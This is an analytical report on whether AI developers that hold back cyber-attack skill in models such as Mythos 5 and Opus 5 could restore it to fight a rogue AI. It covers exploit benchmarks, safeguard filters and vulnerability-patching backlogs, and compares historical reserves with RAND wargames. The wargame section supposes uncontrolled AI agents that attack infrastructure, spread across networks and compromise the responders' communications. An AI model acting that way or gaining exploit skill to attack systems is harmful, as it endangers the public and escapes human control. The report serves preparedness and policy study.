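In OSS-Fuzz, the model looks for unknown flaws at about 830 points in open-source programs and then tries to exploit them. The Firefox test starts from known crashes in an old version of the browser, with some of its defences removed. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, and each model had 410 attempts in total. CyScenarioBench, from the company Irregular, tests whole operations in simulated networks, including recovery from mistakes.

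Opus 5 was almost level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at turning them into attacks. In the Firefox results, Mythos 5 went on to a working exploit in 98% of the attempts where it got at least partway, compared with 60% for Opus 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8. Qu's small models showed a more extreme version of this pattern when they had mastered each operation but could not complete a chain of them.

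The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 may matter more to a restrained developer than the remaining gap. Complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99 without any deliberate cyber training. A developer that leaves a skill out but keeps improving its models may therefore get much of that skill anyway. This improves readiness but makes restraint less effective, because a public model can acquire a dangerous ability that its maker chose not to teach.

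The training choice probably explains part of the remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, but only a second Opus 5 with cyber training could show how much. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on many tests outside cybersecurity, which makes its weakness at exploits stand out. However, the two models differ in other ways, and Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 generation more capable overall. Anthropic also attributed the cyber skill of the earlier Mythos Preview to strong coding and reasoning, so the less limited models may not owe their lead to special training.

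The gap also depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tried an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5. Opus 5 completed the whole attack on one company network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a better-protected network it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. No one actively defended either network. Leaving out cyber training therefore made little visible difference to attacks on small, weakly defended networks.

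Anthropic has not reported how long it would take to train Opus 5 up to the level of Mythos 5. It found that Mythos 5.1, a newer and less limited model, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests.

These tests also mostly measure skill at attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and noted that only one, in which models read threat reports and write detection rules, was explicitly about defence. Writing exploits is relevant to defence, but a developer could measure its model's attacking skill precisely and still have little idea how well the model would remove an intruder from a hospital's network.

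Filters had a far larger effect than any of the training choices. According to Anthropic, the strictest safeguards it tested cut Opus 4.8's CyberGym score from 78.8% to 1.0% and Opus 4.7's from 73.1% to 7.1%. With safeguards on, both models scored zero on the Firefox test. Anthropic can also relax such a filter for individual customers. When Opus 5 came out, members of the Cyber Verification Program could use a less restricted version immediately, so the model accounted for almost none of their restoration time.

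### Tools and settings around the model

Besides access to a strong model, a security team needs to give the model the right code, run programs for it to test, check the results and write reports that other people can act on. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists some of the supporting tools developed around Mythos Preview: custom skills, a framework for automatic scanning and reporting, and a tool that identifies which parts of a system an attacker would target first. Anthropic made these available to qualifying security teams so that they didn't each have to build their own.

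The best available comparison of one model under different set-ups comes from a footnote to the release of Opus 4.7. Anthropic had first reported a CyberGym score of 66.6% for Opus 4.6. It then changed the settings of its *harness*, the software that runs the model during a test, to bring out more of the model's cyber skill. With the same weights, Opus 4.6 scored 73.8%, which meant over a fifth fewer failures.

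Opus 4.7 scored slightly below its predecessor's new CyberGym figure, but would have looked 6.5 points better against the old one. A developer could easily misjudge whether a skill has faded between two versions if it tests them with different tools.

In one set of attempts in Anthropic's ExploitBench results, the software told the model to keep trying if it stopped early. This raised Opus 5's average score from 9.62 to 10.14 out of 16 and Opus 4.8's from 5.02 to 5.45, but the score of Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, fell from 3.37 to 3.17. Software that helps one model may not help another, so a team that gets a new model in an emergency may have to adjust its software before it sees the benefit.

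Both comparisons change the settings of a working harness. Neither compares a model with a full set of defensive tools to the same model without them, so the 7.2 points on CyberGym do not measure the full value of tooling and are probably a small part of it.

Cornelißen's experience suggests that careful checking also matters. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a small AI-assisted search, run by his own site, that has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects. Someone checks each finding and attaches a reproducible demonstration before the project's maintainers see it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws, which Cornelißen credits to the checking rather than the model.

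He has an interest in presenting his project well, and 120 reports is a small sample. But that is eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's average of between seven and eight. The number of reports a typical project receives therefore can't fully explain Anthropic's much lower share of fixes, though some projects receive far more than the average, with dozens of reports each. The type of flaw or the age of the reports may explain some of the difference.

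### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software itself. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for the year to 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
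| Patched | 629 |

The first number, which people usually repeat, counts candidates rather than vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. A row is not always a subset of the one above it, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went directly to maintainers without an outside firm's review.

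Outside reviewers have checked about 17% of the candidates, and about 12% of the reported flaws have a patch. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, and it has a backlog of confirmed flaws that it has not had the capacity to report.

The harshest reading of these numbers is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. It compares the 37,966 findings with the only 217 marked fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. Garrity counted 15 new fixes between early September and early November, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings. He also traced 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and found that attackers had used only two of the 442.

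Cornelißen checked Garrity's figures against Anthropic's dashboard and found the individual numbers correct but some of the conclusions doubtful. The 217 patches are only those marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the dashboard lists 629. The difference may be partly due to timing, since Anthropic reveals the details of a finding only when its disclosure period ends. VulnCheck had noted the same mismatch in a September post, when the dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger 202. By the dashboard's count, maintainers therefore patched another 208 flaws in about two months, not the 15 shown in the ledger.

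Garrity also misreads the jump in duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. The jump is therefore evidence of poor sorting at Anthropic, and readers can infer little from it about how often outsiders find the same flaws.

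His doubts about accuracy are better supported. The dashboard's 94.2% true-positive rate covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed, and it counts flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers will never fix. Reports that skip this review seem to be much weaker. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that were public, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and VulnCheck lists the other nine as still awaiting assessment. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so new flaws are hard to find, but each false report still took someone's time.

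Both sides are measuring only part of Glasswing. The ledger covers open-source software, and Cornelißen points out that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. It also omits work such as Mozilla's 271 fixes in its Firefox browser. A company that owns its code, employs its own engineers and can ship an update has most of what it needs to fix flaws, whereas an open-source project may have one unpaid maintainer with a day job.

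For a reserve, the dashboard is useful mainly as a record of where work piles up. If F is the number of flaws found per month, V the number that people can verify and M the number that maintainers can patch, then over a long period

patches per month ≤ min(F, V, M).

In the two months to November, Anthropic added about 5,900 candidates a month, while maintainers patched about 104. Doubling F would have changed nothing. At 104 a month, patching the 4,458 reported flaws that remain would take about three and a half years, although some will turn out not to need a patch. Users must also install each patch before it protects them.

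The restrictions on Mythos did not create this shortage. According to a longform.social account of Anthropic's May update, maintainers were already struggling with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. At that point they had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14%. Six months and several stronger models later, the patched share for flaws of all severities is 12%. The two groups are not quite comparable, but there is no sign that better models have made the backlog easier to clear.

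Whether a restored reserve would run into the same limit depends on the task. It almost certainly would if the plan is to repair the world's software before a rogue AI can use its flaws. If the plan is to find the computers running the rogue AI and switch them off, success would depend little on open-source maintainers, but it would depend on the owners of those computers.

### Wide access or restricted access

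Restricting a strong cyber model assumes that it is much stronger than what everyone else has. Epoch AI's review supports this for exploits. Its index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. It put GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public that spring, two to three months ahead.

The case is much weaker for finding flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just as Mythos Preview came into use. But Anthropic was also paying for up to $100 million of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, before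 Glasswing began. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier flatly rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

This gives people who favour wide access a good argument. If ordinary models already find most flaws, restricting the best one doesn't keep much from attackers, who have open-weight models only some months behind. Many teams can search for flaws at once, so a thousand teams with a good model may find more than fifty with a slightly better one. Teams outside the programme also gain no experience with the model they might one day need. OpenAI describes its own policy in these terms, with access growing as its safeguards improve.

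The argument for restriction is that a flaw is easier to exploit than to fix. A maintainer has to understand the flaw, write a patch and get it onto millions of machines, while an attacker needs only one working exploit and an unpatched machine. Epoch AI concluded that if Mythos-level skills were widely released, defenders would probably have to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. The dashboard gives little reason to think they could. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

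One compromise is to let anyone search for flaws but limit exploit-writing to users who pass a check. Opus 5's public filters roughly follow this approach. They allow anyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code but block exploit generation and the scanning of finished programs, which attackers are more likely to want. This also hurts defenders, because a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw is real. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery were fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws were serious, and it linked the fewer false alarms to the model's skill with exploits. Blocking that skill makes it harder to check reported flaws, which already have a backlog. Giving verified security teams the unfiltered model and the public the filtered one seems sensible as long as the verification is reliable.

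AI-assisted attacks rose in the autumn of 2026. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that good ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. If so, most victims lacked updates, sound passwords and staff to look after them rather than a stronger model, and an unlocked Mythos would have helped them only if someone had used it to do that routine work. However, the agency can judge only attacks that someone noticed, and the most skilful ones are the least likely to be noticed. Its judgement also concerns people using AI as a tool, and a rogue AI might not depend on the same careless mistakes.

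The rise also doesn't show whether the restrictions worked, because we can't observe what would have happened without them. Attacks might have risen more if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, or less if thousands more defenders had used it all summer. The two attacks on the 442 vulnerabilities Anthropic catalogued are just as hard to interpret, since attackers may have ignored the other flaws because they were minor or because patches arrived first.

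Nobody has yet called on any of these models to stop a rogue AI. Glasswing and Trusted Access also differ from a true latent reserve because their users have worked with the models for months and had time to learn which tools they lacked. A developer that kept such a model from everyone would face the review queue, the unsuitable harness and the negotiations with government for the first time during the emergency.

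## Military and industrial reserves that were kept but rarely used

Governments have spent many billions of dollars over decades on reserve ships, laboratories and factories that they hoped never to need. Some have sat idle for longer than any AI model has existed. In a few cases, reserves were activated at short notice and someone counted what worked.

### Ready for when, for what and with what

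Richard Betts's three questions distinguish between claims about readiness that otherwise sound alike. One of his definitions of readiness, quoted in The Strategy Bridge, is a force's ability to fight "with little or no warning". A force that needs three months to prepare does not meet that definition, however large it is, but it may be enough for a country whose enemies need four months.

In *Military Readiness*, Betts describes how operational readiness competes for money with structural readiness, which includes units that need time in a crisis to gear up. As a made-up example, suppose a unit that can fight tomorrow costs $10 million a year and one that needs three months to prepare costs $2 million. An annual budget of $100 million could fund ten ready units or 50 slower ones, and the better choice depends on how much warning the country will get.

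The question "ready for what?" causes the most trouble in practice, because a reserve built for one emergency often has to serve in another. Hull words the remaining question as "with what", which is about means, while War on the Rocks words it as "what needs to be ready", which requires the planner to choose. An AI developer has to answer both, since it can't keep every skill, tool and team on call.

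The holder of a latent reserve relies on structural readiness. They accept that the capability is not usable today and expect to have enough time to make it usable.

### The sealift test of 2019

The United States keeps cargo ships in reserve to carry vehicles and supplies overseas in a war. Many are in reduced operating status, a level of crewing and maintenance that saves money while a ship is idle and typically lets it activate within five days, according to *MSC Delivers Gear in Support of Cobra Gold 2026* (2026), a report from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

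The Gulf War of 1990–91 was an early test of the five-day promise. gCaptain's *U.S. Transportation Command turbo activation* reports that the Cape Lambert took 60 days and the Cape Diamond took 131. Planning around the average ship would have missed this problem, because a few very late ships can delay an army even when most are on time. The military responded with practice call-ups known as turbo activations.

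A large activation exercise tested the U.S. sealift fleet without notice in September 2019. The Maritime Executive's *Activation Exercise Reveals Challenges Facing U.S. Sealift Fleet* (2019) gives the results from the official after-action report. Of the 33 ships called, 27 (82%) were ready for sea within five days, against a target of 80%. But six of the 27 had faults that would have delayed an immediate mission, so only 21 ships (64%) could have left on one at once.

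The exercise therefore met its target even though more than a third of the ships could not have carried out their task on time. Even the 64% figure may overstate readiness. RAND's *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness* found that turbo activations do not accurately reflect what a ship and its crew would have to do in a real mission, and that some ships had been activated several times and others rarely or never.

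The ships' deadlines are earlier than the rest of the delivery system can reasonably support, so RAND advises against requiring the ships to be ready before the rest of the system is. Having a ship ready on day five doesn't speed up delivery if its cargo reaches the port on day ten. RAND also found that the reserve was paying for crews to keep some obsolete equipment at readiness standards, because the official requirements were out of date.

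Practice does not stop ships from ageing, either. The Navy has a three-part plan to extend the lives of old vessels, buy used ones and build new ones. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the strategy identified a near-term shortage of sealift before new ships could enter service.

The fleet is still useful, however. In 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, the military activated 40 ships from the Ready Reserve Force, the part of the fleet that the Maritime Administration keeps, along with 18 other sealift ships. In February 2026 the Cape Island, another ship from the force, unloaded about 340 vehicles, containers and other items in Thailand for a military exercise. Navy reservists came with it to help run the port operation. Such a trip tests much more of the sealift operation than starting the engines does. The sealift record suggests that idle machines decay, but that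 most ships remain dependable if some crew stay aboard and the ships occasionally go to sea.

### Nuclear testing after 1992

The US nuclear programme is the best counterexample to the view that unused abilities are lost. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the country carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 and has observed a voluntary moratorium since. Officials still express confidence in the weapons and say they could test again if the president ordered it. Maintaining the weapons and resuming tests are separate abilities, though, and the evidence for the first is much better.

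The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the stockpile, relies on computer models and subcritical experiments to maintain its confidence in the weapons. These experiments stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, so they produce no nuclear explosion. The laboratories use supercomputers to compare the results with data from tests before 1992, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 42*. By May 2024 the United States had run 34 such experiments under the moratorium, and the NNSA plans to reach three a year by the end of the decade.

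The directors of the nuclear laboratories assess the stockpile every year and can then report that a weapon needs a test. In August 2024 the head of the NNSA said there were no technical reasons to conduct one. According to Arms Control Today's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*, Marvin Adams, who then ran the agency's defence programmes, told reporters that subcritical experiments and related work could supply the information the agency needed.

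Maintaining this confidence is expensive. For the 2026 fiscal year, the NNSA requested $4.2 billion for the programme that funds much of the research, $1.1 billion more than it had requested a year earlier. The programme covers far more than readiness to test, which has not had its own budget since 2010, so the request does not show how much test readiness costs.

The ability to carry out a test also depends on people. An older NNSA fact sheet describes experienced staff mentoring colleagues too young to have worked on the last test, and a corps of retirees who could return part-time or help interpret old records. But an engineer who was 30 at the last test turned 64 in 2026. The retirees will eventually be unable to pass on what they remember, and the people they taught have never carried out a test themselves.

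Since 1993 the official goal of the United States has been to be able to conduct a nuclear test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision. A 2022 policy set the figure at 36 months for a weapon from the existing stockpile with limited measurements, provided the government overcomes the legal barriers in time. A simple test would take six to ten months, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has called for six months. These figures differ largely because they describe different tests, so any estimate of readiness depends on what the test is for.

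Much of the time needed to prepare a nuclear test has little to do with lost skill. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2012 National Academies of Sciences study that found that environmental, health and safety rules account for more of the response time than technical requirements or restoring equipment. The president can waive those rules by declaring a national emergency. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011), a report to Congress, similarly states that the response time depends on the details of the test, but more on how the government conducts it.

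The official lead time for resuming nuclear tests has hardly changed over 30 years of disuse, but it is a target and a plan, and nobody has checked it by carrying out a test. It could therefore have stayed the same while the ability to test declined. *America's Nuclear Test Readiness Posture* reports considerable uncertainty about how quickly, "or even if", the United States could resume testing.

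In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. This might have shown how well the plan for resuming tests works in practice, but so far it has mostly shown how long a decision can take. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that people in Nevada need not worry about seeing a mushroom cloud. In December the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear what policy would change, if any. In March 2026, nearly five months after the announcement, a senior State Department official told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reports that another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, has since defended preparations to resume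 explosive testing, citing suspected secret Chinese tests.

On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests by others (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the explosion to the kind of hidden test that China is alleged to conduct. Even if preparations for a full nuclear test had begun on the day of the announcement, the official lead time would put that test between October 2027 and October 2028.

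The substitutes need protecting too. In April 2026, a member of Congress from Nevada warned that unstable funding could delay test-site projects that support the stockpile work, according to Exchange Monitor's *EnergySec stresses importance of NNSS and non-explosive tests* (2026).

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argues against resuming nuclear tests. The United States has run many more tests than Russia or China and has much better computer models. In his view, if everyone started testing again, those countries would learn more than the United States and could catch up. Those who favour a test reply that suspected Russian and Chinese tests already leave the United States at a disadvantage. Whether restraint protects a lead in stored knowledge therefore depends partly on whether rivals also hold back, which outsiders find hard to verify when the tests are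 small and underground.

### Vaccine plants that were ready on paper

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, vaccine makers could not supply enough doses before the virus had spread through the US population. In response, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set up three reserve centres for making vaccines. It awarded contracts worth about $400 million in total to the Baltimore company Emergent, the drug company Novartis and the Texas A&M University System (HHS, 2012). Each centre was supposed to be able to deliver at least 50 million finished doses of influenza vaccine within four months of a pandemic.

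The planners knew that an idle factory needs upkeep. HHS's *Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing* (2012) describes options in the Novartis contract for "warm base maintenance" and surge manufacturing, which HHS could extend year by year for up to 25 years. HHS would exercise these options by placing orders, but it never placed one at the Novartis site, which left the programme in 2018 under a new owner.

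The fullest account of what went wrong is *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Before COVID-19, HHS spent about $33 million on six orders, mostly for small batches for research and clinical trials. This averaged around $4 million a year across the programme. Officials told GAO that keeping a single facility ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year.

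In 2018, two years before the pandemic, an internal government review found that two of the three sites were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%. Other companies hesitated to bring work to the sites, partly because they feared the government would push them out in an emergency, and partly because the sites had no record of making approved products. HHS's biomedical agency sought money to keep the sites going, but the department's budgets for 2018 to 2020 did not include it.

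GAO separates *capacity*, meaning buildings and equipment, from *capability*, meaning the trained workers, materials and quality control needed to make a safe product reliably and in volume. (AI researchers use "capability" for what a model can do, which is closer to GAO's "capacity".) The programme had bought only capacity when COVID-19 arrived. HHS spent $779 million to reserve the two remaining sites, which still had to hire staff and create quality systems before they could produce at commercial scale. Their earlier experience with small batches did not necessarily help.

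In April 2021 the Emergent site stopped production for about three months after cross-contamination, and its contract ended that November. Audits found that Texas A&M's main subcontractor kept inconsistent records and did not always follow procedures. No site met the programme's surge goal. Site officials could not tell whether the ingredients they made were used in any vaccine that reached the public.

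Texas A&M CIADM gives a more favourable account of its own centre and calls the decision to found it an important success for the nation. The government turned to the centre in 2020, and other manufacturers used it to produce two vaccine candidates. Having an equipped building was presumably better than having to build one. But the centres failed to work on demand, which is what HHS had paid for.

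The failure is weak evidence for atrophy because the plants, though they looked ready from outside, had never run at commercial scale and so had never acquired the skill to do so. The contracts also specified influenza vaccine, but the plants were needed for a different virus, and even a well-run plant would probably have had some difficulty with that change.

Maintaining the plants would also not clearly have cost more than neglecting them. Keeping two plants ready for five years at the officials' rate would have cost between $300 million and $600 million. HHS would still have had to pay something to reserve them during the pandemic, but they might have been in working order.

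Two COVID-19 vaccines nevertheless reached the public in December 2020, seven months after the government launched its emergency programme. One possible lesson is to rely on larger manufacturers, whose regular commercial work keeps their staff practised. HHS plans to replace the centres by attracting such companies and paying for access to them in an emergency. Some in the industry doubt that this will work without steady funding, because no company can afford to leave production lines empty for the government's future use.

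### How fast organisations and people forget

Economists have a simple model of how an organisation loses what it has learned. Let E_t be a firm's stock of experience in month t, measured in units of output, and q_t the number of units it makes that month. Then

E_t = δE_{t−1} + q_t,

where δ is the share of last month's experience that the firm retains. If δ is 1, the firm forgets nothing. If production stops, the share left after n months is δⁿ, and the time until half is left, the half-life, is

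ln(1/2) / ln δ.

Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, estimated the model from Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner. Each plane took more labour to build after the company cut its output. Lockheed lost roughly 4% of its experience a month (δ = 0.96), which gives a half-life of about 17 months.

Losing half the experience does not make a firm half as good. Labour per unit usually falls with experience in proportion to E^(−b). An old rule of thumb in aircraft manufacture says that each doubling of experience cuts labour per plane by 20%, which makes b about 0.32. Putting the two together gives the following:

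| Months without production | Experience left | Extra labour per plane |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 78% | 8% |
| 12 | 61% | 17% |
| 24 | 38% | 37% |
| 60 | 9% | 120% |

After a year the firm is slower but can still build aeroplanes, and after five years it needs more than twice the labour. These figures go beyond the evidence, because Lockheed slowed its production line but did not shut it for years at a time. Rates also differ between studies. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) estimated that shipyards building Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War lost 25% of their experience a month, a half-life of 2.4 months. Thompson's later reanalysis of the same programme found much slower forgetting, closer to Benkard's rate. Benkard's seventeen-month half-life is best taken as a sign that organisations forget over months and years rather than days.

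The model is also informative about reserves that run at a low level. If output stays constant at q, experience settles at

q / (1 − δ),

so it is proportional to output. A plant that always runs at 7% of capacity ends up with 7% of the experience that full production would give it, whatever its rate of forgetting. This describes the vaccine centres better than decay does.

Individuals also lose skills they don't practice. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Arthur, Bennett and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. Performance had fallen almost not at all within a day of training, but by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then does worse than about 92% of people did just after training.

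People lost more skill at mental tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than at physical tasks and tasks that demand speed. Responding to an attack on a computer network is mostly mental work, and mistakes can do serious damage, so it is probably one of the skills that fade faster. But people generally relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, and the average loss covers very different tasks and kinds of training. That average suggests that a response team that has not practised for a year will have lost a good deal of skill, but it doesn't show how many days the team would need to recover.

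### Where the comparison with AI fails

A stored model's weights do not change unless its developer keeps retraining it, so neither the forgetting formula nor the human evidence applies to them, and δ is 1. Idle ships and out-of-practice pilots are therefore not evidence that a locked model will have lost its skill.

Copying also affects how reliable a reserve is. Each ship is in its own condition, so the military had to activate 33 ships to learn about 33, whereas a developer that tests one copy of a model has tested the weights of every copy. But the copies also fail together. If each of 33 ships independently has a 64% chance of being fit for its mission, a planner can expect about 21 fit ships and be about 99% sure of at least 15. If a model has a 64% chance of being able to handle a new kind of rogue AI, there is a 36% chance that no copy can, however many the developer runs. Keeping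 several different models would reduce that danger, as a mixed fleet does.

Computing capacity is also easier to hold in reserve than a vaccine line. A vaccine factory can make only a limited range of products, and it must meet strict quality rules before anyone can use them. General-purpose AI chips can serve ordinary customers until an emergency and then switch to other work. The developer avoids most of the cost of idle equipment, and its engineers practise running models at scale every day. But just as the vaccine programme had trouble with outside manufacturers, a developer could have trouble with customers, who may not want to depend on chips that can be withdrawn without notice. The developer would have to agree in advance which work it can interrupt.

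AI may replace some of the people whose skills would otherwise fade. If a model can read the procedures, write the missing tools and guide new staff, the organisation keeps part of its experience for as long as it keeps its files. Neither Lockheed nor the vaccine plants had this option. However, it works only for what someone has learned and written down, so a model couldn't pass on lessons from a defence that nobody had ever run. The vaccine plants had a similar gap, because they had never learned to produce at commercial scale.

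Another difference favours the historical reserves. The physics of a nuclear explosion is the same as in 1992, and a tank still fits in a ship's hold. A restrained developer's task changes as its rivals improve. Over the 17 months in which a firm with Lockheed's rate of forgetting would lose half its experience, METR's trend implies that the length of task the best AI systems can handle grows by a factor of

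2^(17/3.6) ≈ 26.

One measure describes an organisation's experience and the other describes tasks that a computer can mostly check, so the two are not equivalent. Still, obsolescence appears much faster than forgetting. A developer that protects its team against atrophy but leaves its model frozen would be guarding against forgetting, the slower problem.

### Which lessons carry over

Staff, suppliers, procedures and permissions can't be copied from a backup, and they caused most of the delays in the historical cases. An AI developer's engineers would probably stay in practice because they run models for customers every day, but that general practice may not be enough. The vaccine plants made small trial batches, which did not prepare them for commercial production. Similarly, engineers who keep a chatbot online all year may never have deployed a model inside a hospital's network while an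 intruder was in it.

Permissions resemble the nuclear case most closely. Regulations account for more of the lead time for a nuclear test than technical work does, and the negotiations that kept Anthropic's models offline for weeks in 2026 were not about lost skill either. But a president can waive rules by declaring an emergency, while a developer can't give itself the right to enter someone else's network and can only ask beforehand. HHS did something similar when it included a right to priority for its orders in the vaccine contracts. That right secured factory space in 2020, but not experienced workers to staff it.

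Agreements made in advance also need upkeep. The vaccine programme suffered from high turnover among the government's contracting officers, and new officers knew little about their sites. A developer's agreement with a power company could have the same problem if the people who understood it have changed jobs.

To copy the nuclear programme and keep an unused ability credible through substitutes for using it, a developer would need three things that the weapons laboratories have. The laboratories can check their simulations against an archive of more than a thousand real tests. The chain reaction gives them a clear physical boundary, so they can practise almost everything on the permitted side of it. They have also had large budgets for decades.

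A developer with a finished, locked model could maintain some confidence in it by running it privately in simulated networks and comparing the results with past incidents, much as the nuclear laboratories compare theirs with old explosions. It would have few incidents to draw on, since nobody has yet fought a rogue AI on any scale. A developer that never trained the skill is much worse off, because it has nothing to run in the simulation. There may also be no equivalent of the subcritical experiment, because a model that can rehearse breaking into a network already has the ability its maker chose to leave out. The nuclear case therefore supports confidence in abilities that an organisation used heavily before stopping, but offers little support for relying on abilities that nobody has ever built.

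These cases also show that holders' reports on their own reserves can be misleading. The sealift exercise met its official target although six of the ships counted as successes could not have started their missions on time. The nuclear lead time has stood for 30 years without a test. The vaccine programme's records were misleading in a different way. HHS officials told GAO that they avoided formally declaring sites ready to support other vaccine developers because the agency would then have owed fees it could not afford. They also found it difficult to assess what an idle site could do. An AI developer has its own reasons not to check its reserve, since a serious check would use expensive chips and staff, and might reveal that the reserve that makes its restraint seem safe does not exist.

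## Crisis exercises and the cost of practising

A developer can test its reserve by staging an emergency. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through what they would do in an invented crisis. In a drill, they do the work with real equipment while being timed. Tabletop exercises are cheap and harm nobody, and most of the public evidence on how people would respond to a rogue AI comes from them. They can show that a plan lacks a step, but not how long that step would take.

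### RAND's rogue AI games

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a RAND game called Robot Insurgency. The players played the US president's most senior national security advisers. In the first turn, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that similar attacks had occurred around the world. Nobody told them who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. In each turn, they had to recommend a response to the president.

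In every run, the recommendations depended on who the players thought had attacked. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks, which would be hard for the United States to combine with the first response.

This adds something to the arithmetic of warning time. The time spent deciding, D, has two parts: the time A that it takes to find out who is responsible, and the time C that it takes to choose a response. A response that depends on the culprit arrives in time only if

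A + C + R ≤ W.

In the invented example of a locked model, the developer has ten days' warning and could respond on day seven. If it first had to wait a week to learn who was attacking, as the players did, it could not respond until day 14 and would miss the deadline.

Some responses make sense whoever is behind the attack, so A doesn't matter for them. The players named several, including strengthening defences around critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker may have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and drones. A restrained developer's reserve would probably contain some responses of this kind, such as repairing a hospital's network, and others that make sense only against certain attackers, such as sending an AI into foreign computers.

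Besides lacking attribution, the players did not know which vulnerable machines were in use across the country, or whether the government could switch off the riskiest ones without switching off everything. Switching off only the riskiest would require the cooperation of the companies that build and run them, many of them possibly foreign. The players had no response plan and no rules of engagement for an opponent that is software. In all four runs, players wanted to counterattack in the second turn but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group realised that the rogue AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to coordinate any response.

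At least some players in every run also thought that defending against such attacks would require AI, and wanted a playbook for developing and deploying it quickly. Someone would still have to build the AI reserve they were hoping for. They noted that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies, so the government might need to partner with those companies.

RAND's four two-hour games provide limited evidence. Players predictably asked for the attacker's identity, since the designers had withheld it. The sharp differences between their preferred responses are more informative. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts rather than current or former officials, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials. Nobody played an AI developer, although a developer would have to unlock the model. The week between turns was scripted, so the games could not measure how long attribution or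 anything else would take.

War on the Rocks argues for designing wargames like experiments, with controlled variables and enough runs for statistical analysis. RAND may move a little in that direction. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players a tool for rapid attribution, or a ready-made playbook to criticise, to find out how much either helps.

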